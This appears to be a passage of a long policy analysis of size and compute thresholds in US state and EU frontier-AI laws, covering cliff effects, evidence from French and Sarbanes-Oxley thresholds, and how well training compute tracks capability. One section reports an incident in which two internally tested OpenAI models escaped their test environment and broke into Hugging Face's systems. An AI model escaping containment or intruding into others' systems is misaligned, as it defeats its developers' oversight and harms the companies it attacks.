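A minimum safety level of 0.4 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product was already above that level without the rule. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.4, alone if necessary, and would still make a small profit by doing so. The generalist therefore spends nothing on safety and earns slightly more than before, while the specialist loses most of its profit.

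Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version there is always some weak rule for the specialist alone that backfires, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. A safety minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

In this example, safety doubles and both companies earn more when both face suitable minimums. They wouldn't reach this result without a rule that makes the specialist's promise binding, because the specialist moves last and could raise its profit by doing less than it promised.

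The model does not directly test exemptions by size, because its two companies differ in role rather than size and neither competes with a rival developer. It is more useful as a warning about the startup investors' proposal to regulate only the use of AI, which is roughly equivalent to a rule for the specialist alone. Frontier duties fall mainly on the generalist, and in one numerical example with three specialists, a rule for the generalist alone slightly improved safety in all three of their fields.

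The model suggests that an exemption could go wrong if a small developer's customers must still meet safety rules for medicine or finance. The developer might leave the safety work to them, and many of them will be startups too. However, the model assumes that these customers can supply the missing safety. A company that makes hospital software can check the answers its product gives, but it probably can't remove the underlying AI model's ability to help design a virus.

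### Customers may ask for what the law doesn't

An exemption saves a developer money only if nobody else demands the same work. A bank that wants to build on a startup's model may ask for a risk assessment or an audit before it signs, whatever the startup's revenue. Insurers could add to the pressure. According to Brundage and colleagues, some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. A business without cover has a reason to prefer models that an outsider has checked. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence.

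If most large customers behave this way, an exempt challenger that wants to sell to them will still have to pay for much of the work. But the exemption would let it start with the one assessment a customer wants and put off the rest.

An exemption might even reduce a challenger's sales. Suppose a startup's model is as safe as the market leader's, but a hospital can't tell. The leader has published a framework that it must follow by law, and in Illinois an auditor has to check it every year. The startup can only assure the hospital that its model is safe. The hospital may then choose the leader, even at a higher price, much as websites kept the biggest vendors after the GDPR. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting small developers opt in to the same audits and penalties, so that a startup could gain credibility when it needed it.

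Market pressure is weakest where frontier laws are most needed. Brundage and colleagues point out that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to businesses or even releasing a model. Such a developer has few customers to satisfy. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

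Some smaller developers published safety frameworks before any state required one. Cohere was one of 16 companies that promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it released its framework the following year. Magic, a startup that builds coding models, published a policy in 2024. So small companies sometimes think a framework is worth the effort. But these cases predate the state laws, so they don't show whether exempting small developers makes them more or less willing to publish one voluntarily.

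A voluntary framework is also worth less to a customer than a compulsory one. Under California's SB 53, an exempt frontier developer that publishes a framework has no duty to follow it and faces no fine for misleading people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

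## Do firms stay small or split up to avoid a threshold?

Some firms deliberately stay below a threshold, but probably fewer than the best-known studies imply. They are most likely to do so when the rule is expensive to comply with, the firm grows slowly and the measured quantity is easy to adjust. An AI developer whose revenue triples every year has little reason to keep it below $500 million, but it has more reason to trim a training run that would end slightly above a compute threshold.

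### How a cliff works

A cliff effect is a jump in obligations at a threshold, which gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, and crossing $500 million in revenue adds $10 million a year in those costs. At exactly $500 million, it makes $100 million in profit. At $520 million, it makes $104 million before compliance costs and $94 million after. Its profit doesn't return to $100 million until revenue reaches $550 million.

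width of the range = yearly cost of the duties ÷ profit margin

With a 5% margin, the range would extend to $700 million. But $10 million is a high figure for the cost of frontier duties. If they cost $2.5 million a year, which is closer to the available estimates, and the margin is 20%, the range is only $12.5 million wide.

A company's growth rate matters more than either figure. A company that grows 3% a year needs more than three years to get from $500 million to $550 million, and it might well decide to wait. A laboratory that triples its revenue each year covers the same range in about a month. Because the state laws count revenue over a whole calendar year, it may never report a figure inside the range, going from $300 million one year to $900 million the next. It would have to turn away $400 million in sales, worth $80 million in profit, to stay exempt and save $10 million.

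Many young laboratories make no profit, but their investors pay for growth. If investors value a laboratory at a hypothetical 20 times its revenue, giving up $10 million in sales lowers its value by $200 million.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, give a fuller model, which they apply to French firms with 50 or more employees. A manager of ability α who employs n workers produces αf(n). Output rises more slowly as n grows, because one manager has only so much attention. If w is the wage, profit is:

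αf(n) − wn, with up to 49 workers

αf(n) − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Here τ is slightly above 1 and acts as a tax on every worker, while F is a fixed cost. Less able managers run small firms that the rule doesn't affect, and the most able run large firms and pay both the tax and the fixed cost. Some managers in between would have run a somewhat larger firm but stop at 49 employees. In one illustration, a 1% tax and a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage leave no firms between 49 and 60 employees.

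A tax shrinks every firm above the threshold, while a fixed cost mainly discourages firms close to it from growing past it. Frontier duties look mostly like a fixed cost, so they should distort fewer companies than French labour law does. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, also distinguish a one-time cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees. Writing a first safety framework is that kind of cost, so a laboratory that has already paid it gains less by shrinking back below the threshold.

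### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Using data from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues found more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer just above, than the usual smooth decline in the number of firms as size increases would predict. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and reduced French output by 3.4%.

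Much of that loss comes from unemployment, because French wages don't fall easily when demand for workers drops. With fully flexible wages, the estimate is 1.3%. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2017), in *Size-based regulations and firm growth*, add that even the lower estimate assumes the money firms spend on complying is wasted. If it pays for something useful, such as the works council's budget, the loss with flexible wages is only 0.02% of output in manufacturing. They also say the rules may bring benefits that justify their cost. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to what a threshold would cost in another industry with different rules.

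A threshold could do more damage if it discouraged innovation. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found a drop in the share of innovating firms just below 50 employees. When demand grew in the countries a firm exported to, the firm usually innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules that start at 50 employees reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

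The reduction occurred only in incremental patents. A firm with a major invention expects to grow far past 50 employees, so the threshold hardly affects its decision. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, where people worry that an exemption might hold back a serious challenger.

In both studies' data, many of the firms with 49 employees may really have had more. Researchers have often used the headcounts that employers state on tax returns, which officials rarely check. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted workers from payroll records instead, and the spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold declared too few workers, and the share rose to about 70% at 50. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49. Many firms seem to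 have kept growing and avoided the duties by reporting fewer workers.

Later French data support a similar conclusion. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, a study for the government think tank France Stratégie, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) found that 1,213 firms declared 49 employees on their 2018 tax returns and only 537 declared 50. Payroll data showed no marked cluster just below 50, but they did show a slight excess of firms with 30 to 50 employees, and these firms grew a little more slowly than others. The threshold may therefore discourage some growth well before a firm reaches it, but the effect is modest.

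The evidence on splitting is mixed. Garicano and colleagues report that some French firms split into several legal entities, but that this had little effect on the overall cost of the rules. Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for splitting and found no sign of it, or of firms replacing employees with machines, interns or apprentices.

### American companies below $75 million

The closest American parallel to an AI audit is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires listed companies to assess their financial controls and have an outside auditor confirm the result. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million, and Congress later permanently exempted them from the auditor's check. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that companies' audit costs generally rose when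 they crossed the threshold and lost the exemption.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, used 6,946 yearly observations to compare exempt companies with slightly larger ones that had to comply, before and after the law. The law made exempt companies about 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay below $75 million, when the average chance was 77%. These companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news in the second quarter, just before regulators measured the float.

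Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found that companies cluster below three thresholds and estimated that the rules cost companies near them between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. An earlier draft examined how companies stayed below $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, and found that they mostly replaced shares with debt and left investment unchanged. Gao and colleagues, however, found lower investment. The difference matters because borrowing more to avoid a rule does less harm than investing less. The study by Ewens and colleagues covers many more years, from 1994 to 2018, but it mostly compares different companies instead of following the same ones over time.

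Firms may not cluster just below a threshold if crossing it adds only light duties. Before 2012, companies below $700 million gained only 15 extra days to file their reports, and Ewens and colleagues found no clustering there. Clustering appeared after Congress attached larger exemptions to the same figure. California's basic disclosures seem closer to the pre-2012 case, and Illinois's yearly audit to the later one.

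The cluster at $75 million was also fairly small. In *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million after the law than the 1,121 expected, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010. A small cluster can mean that complying with a rule costs little or that avoiding it costs a lot. Dharmapala leans towards the first explanation because other research suggests that companies can lower their public float without great expense.

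Banks face a similar threshold under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which capped debit-card fees for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The cap takes a share of income from every card payment, so it works like the tax in the French model and should affect banks well above the threshold. A bank close to $10 billion might slow its growth, or it might wait and then buy another bank, crossing the threshold by enough to make up for the lost fee income.

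### What a laboratory could do about its revenue

*More on SB 53*, a blog post written during the bill's final stage in California's Legislature, cites the French threshold as a warning. It argues that a revenue exemption can discourage growth and leave fewer challengers to compete with the largest firms. The exemption seems unlikely to discourage growth at a successful laboratory, whose revenue would pass the threshold too quickly for it to matter. The effect is more plausible for a developer whose sales have levelled off at $490 million.

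Ewens and colleagues note that revenue is also harder to adjust than public float. Regulators measure float on one day a year, so a temporary fall in the share price is enough to keep a firm under the threshold, while a state revenue test covers twelve months of sales.

A laboratory could still delay some revenue until the next year. If it expected $510 million by the end of December, it could start a $15 million contract in January instead, finish the year at $495 million and stay exempt for another year. If its revenue was growing fast, it would cross the threshold the next year anyway, so the delay would save it only one year of compliance costs.

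Splitting a company wouldn't help much, because the state laws count the revenue of affiliates under common control. Its founders would have to give up control of one part, a large sacrifice to save a few million dollars a year. The affiliates rule is more likely to affect investment deals, because it gives a large company that invests in a small frontier laboratory a reason not to take control.

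A laboratory could also reduce its revenue by letting another company sell access to its model. Suppose a cloud company collects $800 million from customers and pays the laboratory $300 million. If the contract makes the cloud company the seller, the laboratory's revenue is probably $300 million, although the model reaches just as many people.

*More on SB 53* expects large companies outside the AI industry to avoid the full duties by licensing a smaller developer's model and customising it. It counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, any of which would owe those duties if it trained a frontier model. The post concedes that most would license a model even without the law, because training a frontier model is expensive. A reader questioned whether customising a model avoids the duties, since the bill's compute count includes the original training run.

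The post also objects that a small developer's model is no safer than a large one's. It attributes the exemption to political compromise and advises companies to plan for it to end. Companies that follow this advice have less reason to arrange their business to qualify for the exemption. By contrast, each postponement of Section 404 raised hopes of a permanent exemption among companies below $75 million.

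### Staying just under a compute threshold

Training compute is easier to keep below a threshold than revenue, because the developer chooses it in advance and a small cut weakens the model only slightly. Suppose a model's prediction error falls by 10% whenever compute rises tenfold. A developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would have an error about 0.5% higher. If it had planned 10^27 FLOP and cut the run to just under 10^26, the error would be about 11% higher. Heim and Koessler's point that avoiding a compute test means building a weaker model therefore applies much more to large cuts than to small ones.

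A new laboratory that stays below 10^26 FLOP does not become a frontier developer under the state laws. A large developer that already has frontier models gains less by keeping a new model below the threshold. It doesn't have to publish the report that California requires for each new frontier model, but its framework and other company-wide duties continue.

The developer might recover the lost ability in ways the law doesn't count, such as using better training data or more compute when the model answers questions. California also has no rule on synthetic data, so the developer could generate a lot of data with one model and leave that compute out of the next model's total.

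Chipmakers have designed products around a technical threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate reduced from 600 to 400. The government rewrote the threshold a year later.

It is not clear whether any developer has trimmed a training run for the same reason. Most developers don't publish their training compute, so nobody can chart it the way firm sizes were charted to reveal the spike at 49 employees. Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but more efficient training would also explain that, and Anthropic has to meet the company-wide duties anyway.

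Secrecy also makes misreporting possible, and the French evidence suggests that firms may misreport more often than they stay small. The nearest documented case in AI regulation is the earlier New York rule, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very many decided they weren't. French researchers could check for misreporting by comparing tax returns with payroll records. To check compute, a regulator would need a similar second source, such as records from the companies that rent out chips.

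The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, so developers gain less by staying just under the EU's threshold, but they are also less certain whether the law will apply to them.

### Ways to soften a cliff

Lawmakers can make a threshold less abrupt, but each method makes the law more complicated or leaves some developers uncovered for longer. The table follows a laboratory that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and whose revenue triples every year, from $100 million in 2026 to $300 million in 2027, $900 million in 2028 and $2.7 billion in 2029.

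| Design | When its duties begin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million in the previous calendar year, as in the state laws | January 2029 | Up to a year without full duties |
| $500 million over the latest 12 months, recalculated monthly | About July 2028 | More accounting, and less warning |
| Half the duties above $250 million and half above $750 million, using the previous year | January 2028, then January 2029 | Two sets of rules, and some duties for smaller companies |
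| Previous-year test plus a one-year grace period | January 2030 | Another year without full duties |
| Average of the previous three years above $500 million | January 2030 | Slow to cover companies that grow fast |
| Five consecutive years above $500 million | January 2033 | Exempts a company long after it has become very large |

Duties that rise in steps reduce the penalty for crossing any one threshold. In the first example, a single $10 million cost left a company worse off across a $50 million range. Four steps of $2.5 million each would create four ranges of $12.5 million. These add up to the same $50 million, but a company would have much less to lose at each step and would pass it sooner. The FRONTIER Act's tiers work partly this way. Steps suit duties that a law can divide, such as by requiring reports first and audits later, but a single audit can't usefully be split.

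A grace period gives a company time to prepare and, if it's growing, to get beyond the range where compliance lowers its profit. It does little for a company that expects to stay in that range. France already had a grace period when researchers found the spike in firms with 49 employees. Before 2019, a firm had to exceed the threshold for 12 months out of three years, and then had another year to comply.

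Since 2020 a French firm has had to stay above a threshold for five years in a row before the duties apply, and one full year below it resets the count. Some deputies in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, wanted three years instead. They warned that the longer period and the reset would encourage firms to plan over several years how to avoid the duties. A firm could exceed 50 employees for four years, drop below for one and start again. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the reform had not yet changed the pattern in the payroll data.

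Averaging revenue over several years makes it harder for a firm to gain by moving revenue between years. Under a three-year average, shifting $15 million from December to January changes the average by only $5 million. But averaging also delays the end of the exemption. The laboratory in the table would still be exempt throughout 2029 after earning $900 million in 2028.

Another method is to set a lower threshold for leaving a category than for entering it. Until December 2005, American companies that had passed $75 million in public float could regain their exemption only if both their float and their revenue stayed below $25 million for two years. This discourages companies from shrinking to regain an exemption, but it gives those still below the entry threshold a stronger reason to stay there.

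The state laws cover a developer only if it exceeds both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so fewer companies face a sudden increase in duties when they cross one. This also makes avoidance easier, because a company needs to stay below only one of the two. A laboratory with $2 billion in revenue can escape the duties by keeping every model slightly under 10^26 FLOP. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the laboratory would have to stay below both, but the law would then cover thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

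For fast-growing laboratories, being covered too late is probably a bigger problem than staying small or splitting up to avoid the threshold. A grace period or a test that averages revenue over a long period would leave a company uncovered while it multiplied in size, even though it has little incentive to stay below the threshold. It seems better to phase in duties under the revenue test, with lighter ones starting earlier and a few months to prepare for the heavier ones.

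## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

Training compute still separates frontier models from the many small ones, but it has become a poor guide to which frontier models are the most capable. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the compute threshold in all three state laws. Cheaper computing is also bringing more models above the threshold, and many of them will be much less capable than the leading ones.

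### What Anthropic disclosed

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the initial training run. Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of training runs, guessed in a reply to the post that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's strongest models, took more than 10^26 operations and that several of its Opus models took less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. If those models are below the threshold, that estimate was at least three times too high. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high,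 so anyone who uses them to count the models a law covers may count too many.

Anthropic's figure may also differ from a legal count. Under California's law, if a developer builds three models on a base model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the full 6 × 10^25 counts towards each model's total. A company describing its research might count differently, so a model close to 10^26 FLOP could fall above or below that number depending on the method.

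### What this means for the state laws

Anthropic remains a large frontier developer when it releases a smaller model. But most of California's duties concern the developer's frontier models, and a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP isn't one, however capable it is.

The safety framework, the report due with each release, and the summaries of risk from internal use are required only for the company's frontier models. A developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other models, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A company could therefore train the best model in the world with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and not have to report on it to the state.

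Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so Californians have probably lost little information so far, but they no longer have a legal guarantee of getting it. A competitor in the same position could publish nothing about such a model, and the state would have no grounds under these duties to object.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic's draft bill also uses, probably covers more of these models. Any below it could still qualify because of their capabilities.

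### Better methods need less compute

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better designs, data and training methods. To measure that progress, researchers have to separate it from the effect of using more compute.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* first puts models on a single scale, using their scores on many different benchmarks. The best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch then combines the scores with data on training compute. In simplified form, the calculation is:

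capability = a × log₁₀(training compute) + b × years

yearly efficiency gain = 10^(b ÷ a)

If a year of better methods improves capability 0.78 times as much as a tenfold increase in compute, it is equivalent to using 10^0.78, or about six, times as much compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about that size in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, a developer would need only about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

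Over two years, that compounds to a 36-fold gain (6 × 6). The table shows what a developer would need to match a two-year-old model that took 10^26 FLOP. It includes threefold and tenfold rows because the true rate is uncertain. The costs assume $1 per 10^18 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over two years | Compute needed to match the older model | Cost of that compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $11 million |
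| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.8 million |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a model trained exactly at the state threshold with less compute than the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At that rate, a developer could match it with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by February 2027.

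These calculations assume that gains measured across many models apply to every developer and every ability. That probably overstates what a newcomer could do, since some of the best methods are secret. A newcomer's model may also do well on benchmarks without matching the older model at harder, less familiar work. On the other hand, the estimates of training compute behind the sixfold figure may be wrong. If recent models used less compute than researchers assumed, methods have improved faster than that figure suggests.

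How much this drift matters depends on the law's purpose. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, it remains dangerous when models can reach it with less compute, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more of the models that have it. If the law is meant to give the state an early look at new abilities, it matters less that old ones come to require less compute. The more serious problem then is that some of the newest models are also below the threshold.

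### Reinforcement learning after the first run

Scaling laws predict a model's error after pretraining, the initial run in which it learns to predict text. Two models with nearly the same error at that point can have very different abilities after reinforcement learning.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives some examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, the usual measure of prediction error, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 to o3's 149.

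A regulator that looked only at pretraining would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. California's law also counts reinforcement learning, which helps if that stage uses a lot of compute. But suppose one developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and little for anything else, while another uses 6 × 10^25 for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for very effective reinforcement learning. Only the first developer's model would legally be a frontier model, even though the second's may well be more capable.

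The timing also suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. That was roughly when the first reasoning models appeared and investment in reinforcement learning increased. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but the loss figures make this more plausible.

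Some people at the leading laboratories are looking for a better measure than training compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan answered that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, that a developer can change the loss by changing how it trains or tests the model, and that a limit on loss would push work towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

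A compute threshold that counts both stages avoids that last problem, because a developer gains nothing by moving operations from one stage to the other. The compute total is also harder to alter by changing the format of a test. So loss may be a useful research measure, but it would make a worse legal threshold than compute.

### Compute spent when people use the model

A model's abilities also depend on how much computing it can use while working on a task, which does not count as training compute. To measure this effect in *More compute, more capability*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models different token budgets and recorded which tasks they completed.

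About 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%. No model completed a larger exercise, a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The institute also estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, though their training compute was the same in both cases.

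That extra ability takes far less computing than training does. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP, ignoring the extra work of handling long texts. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over a million times as much. Adding one user's computing to the legal total would therefore not change whether a model crossed the threshold.

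Training compute could still rank models correctly if they all gained equally from a larger token budget, but AISI found that newer models gain more. When it used 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, progress over the past year looked about 60% faster. The gains seem largest on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as coding. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

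These results also complicate capability tests. A regulator that stopped a test at 2.5 million tokens could clear a model that a well-funded attacker would run for much longer.

### What compute can still tell a regulator

Compute still matters, because a developer that uses more of it with the same methods and data should get a better model. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic fit this pattern, since the company's strongest models probably used the most compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though much of it goes to experiments that no training total includes.

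Training compute is a much less reliable guide to capability when comparing models from different companies or different years. Using its best methods, Anthropic may need only 8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a model that takes another company 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a large model from last year may be weaker than a small one from this year. The state threshold is now close to the range where these differences determine which models it covers.

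International limits on AI would face the same difficulty. backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster could soon train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, which is a lot of computing. Another threefold gain would bring the requirement below the states' threshold.

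### Forecasts of too many covered models

The more familiar complaint about fixed thresholds is that they will eventually cover too many models. In their forecast to 2028, Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided each year's total among models of different sizes based on past patterns. They produced a range of results because the inputs are uncertain.

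One forecast gives a 90% range of 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. It also projects that the number of new models above each threshold will keep rising each year, so a regulator that could handle the workload in 2026 might not be able to in 2028.

No public count from late 2026 shows whether the number of models above 10^25 FLOP is on course to reach the forecast range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4, or roughly 13 a year. Starting from 30, developers would have to add about 21 a year to reach 103, a moderate increase that seems likely as computing gets cheaper. To reach 306, they would have to add about 79 a year, six times the earlier rate.

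The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are in more doubt. Grok-3 was the first model to pass that figure, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Epoch's central projection was that about 30 notable models would pass it by the start of 2027. Anthropic has released several of the leading models of 2026, but most of them were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If other laboratories have become similarly efficient, Epoch's cautious figure of 10 may be closer. These counts also depend on public estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's correction suggests that such estimates can be significantly too high.

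### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning's alternative, which Heim and Koessler also mention, is a relative threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A small regulator could plan for that number, and lawmakers wouldn't have to keep revising the threshold.

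A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the number of covered models stable, but it may pick the wrong ones because training compute is a weaker sign of who is ahead than it used to be. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would miss the same Claude models that the state laws miss.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department's CAISI to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead of their training compute, and to update the definition regularly. This would cover developers that train capable models with less compute better than any threshold set as a multiple of the largest training run, but it would still require a first filter to choose which models to test. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP or less could probably serve as that filter.

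### Why California's law did not apply to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and no duty under California's SB 53 applied. The incident raised the question of whether the compute threshold had already left a serious case outside the rules.

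Accounts of the reason differ. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, which suggests that the law doesn't cover them. McCandlish has instead pointed to the compute threshold. The statute better supports a third explanation, that the breach wasn't the kind of incident developers have to report.

Developers must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more" of their frontier models, and the statute doesn't limit this duty to models that the public can use. It also has separate rules on risks from internal use. A finished model is still covered while it is being tested. A model partway through training may not be, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer planned to use 3 × 10^26 operations and the model escaped after 8 × 10^25, it might not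 yet be a frontier model.

McCandlish's explanation would be complete if both OpenAI models were below the compute threshold, because reporting would then have been optional. OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute, so the explanation is possible but unproven.

Even for a model far above the threshold, the breach doesn't easily fit the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported that it caused deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. That leaves only the provision on models that deceive their own developers. A lawyer could argue that some escapes qualify under it, but breaking into another company's systems isn't enough by itself. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials concluded that the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold.

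The narrow definition of an incident was the gap that mattered most. Neither a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP nor explicit coverage of models in testing would, on its own, have made the breach a critical safety incident unless the deception provision applied. A broader definition would have required a report if at least one of the models was above the compute threshold. OpenAI's request also includes this change, which would make developers watch for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

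SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The July breach would have been much more likely to qualify, at least if the model exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

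California may now change both the definition of an incident and the range of companies covered. The recommendations the Governor announced in November 2026 would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would mean the compute threshold no longer decides who must meet those standards, though legislators may well add a size limit when they write the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start work on the recommendations with the Legislature in January.

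## Which capable developers fall outside the rules?

Several capable developers fall outside the state frontier laws, mostly because their models used too little compute rather than because of low revenue. No developer is publicly known to have both trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earned $500 million or less, so no company is known to be exempt because of revenue alone. Perhaps four companies could meet both conditions without outsiders knowing: Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Mistral.

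Capable developers can fall outside the rules in three ways, which critics of exemptions often conflate. A developer with a very large model can be exempt from most duties because its revenue is too low. A developer of any size can be exempt from all of them because its best model falls below the compute threshold. And a foreign developer can be legally covered even though the regulator cannot in practice make it comply. Abolishing the revenue test would bring in only the low-revenue developers with very large models. It would not cover a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or help California enforce its rules against a company in Beijing that ignores them.

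### Eight developers under three sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to eight developers as of December 2026, when the state revenue test uses 2025 sales. Most developers publish neither their revenue nor their training compute, so many entries are estimates, marked "est." The last column uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Developer | Revenue in 2025 | Compute of strongest model, in FLOP | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act bill |
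|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Little or none (est.) | Not published | Basic duties if it has passed 10^26, otherwise none | None while it offers no model in the EU | Lowest tier if it has passed 10^26, otherwise outside |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Below $500 million (est.) | Not published | Same | All, for any model above 10^25 that it offers in the EU | At least the lowest tier if it has passed 10^26, otherwise outside |
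| Reflection AI | Below $500 million (est.) | Not published | Same | Same | Same |
| Mistral | Below $500 million (est.) | At least 2.1 × 10^25 (est., for a 2024 model) | None, unless a newer model has passed 10^26 | All | Outside, unless a newer model has passed 10^26 |
| DeepSeek | Not published; at most about $200 million a year in early 2025 (est.) | At least 3.3 × 10^24 (est., for a 2024 model) | Probably none | All, if a newer model has passed 10^25 | Probably outside |
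| Moonshot | Not published | 0.9 to 3.1 × 10^25 (est.) | Probably none | Probably all | Probably outside |
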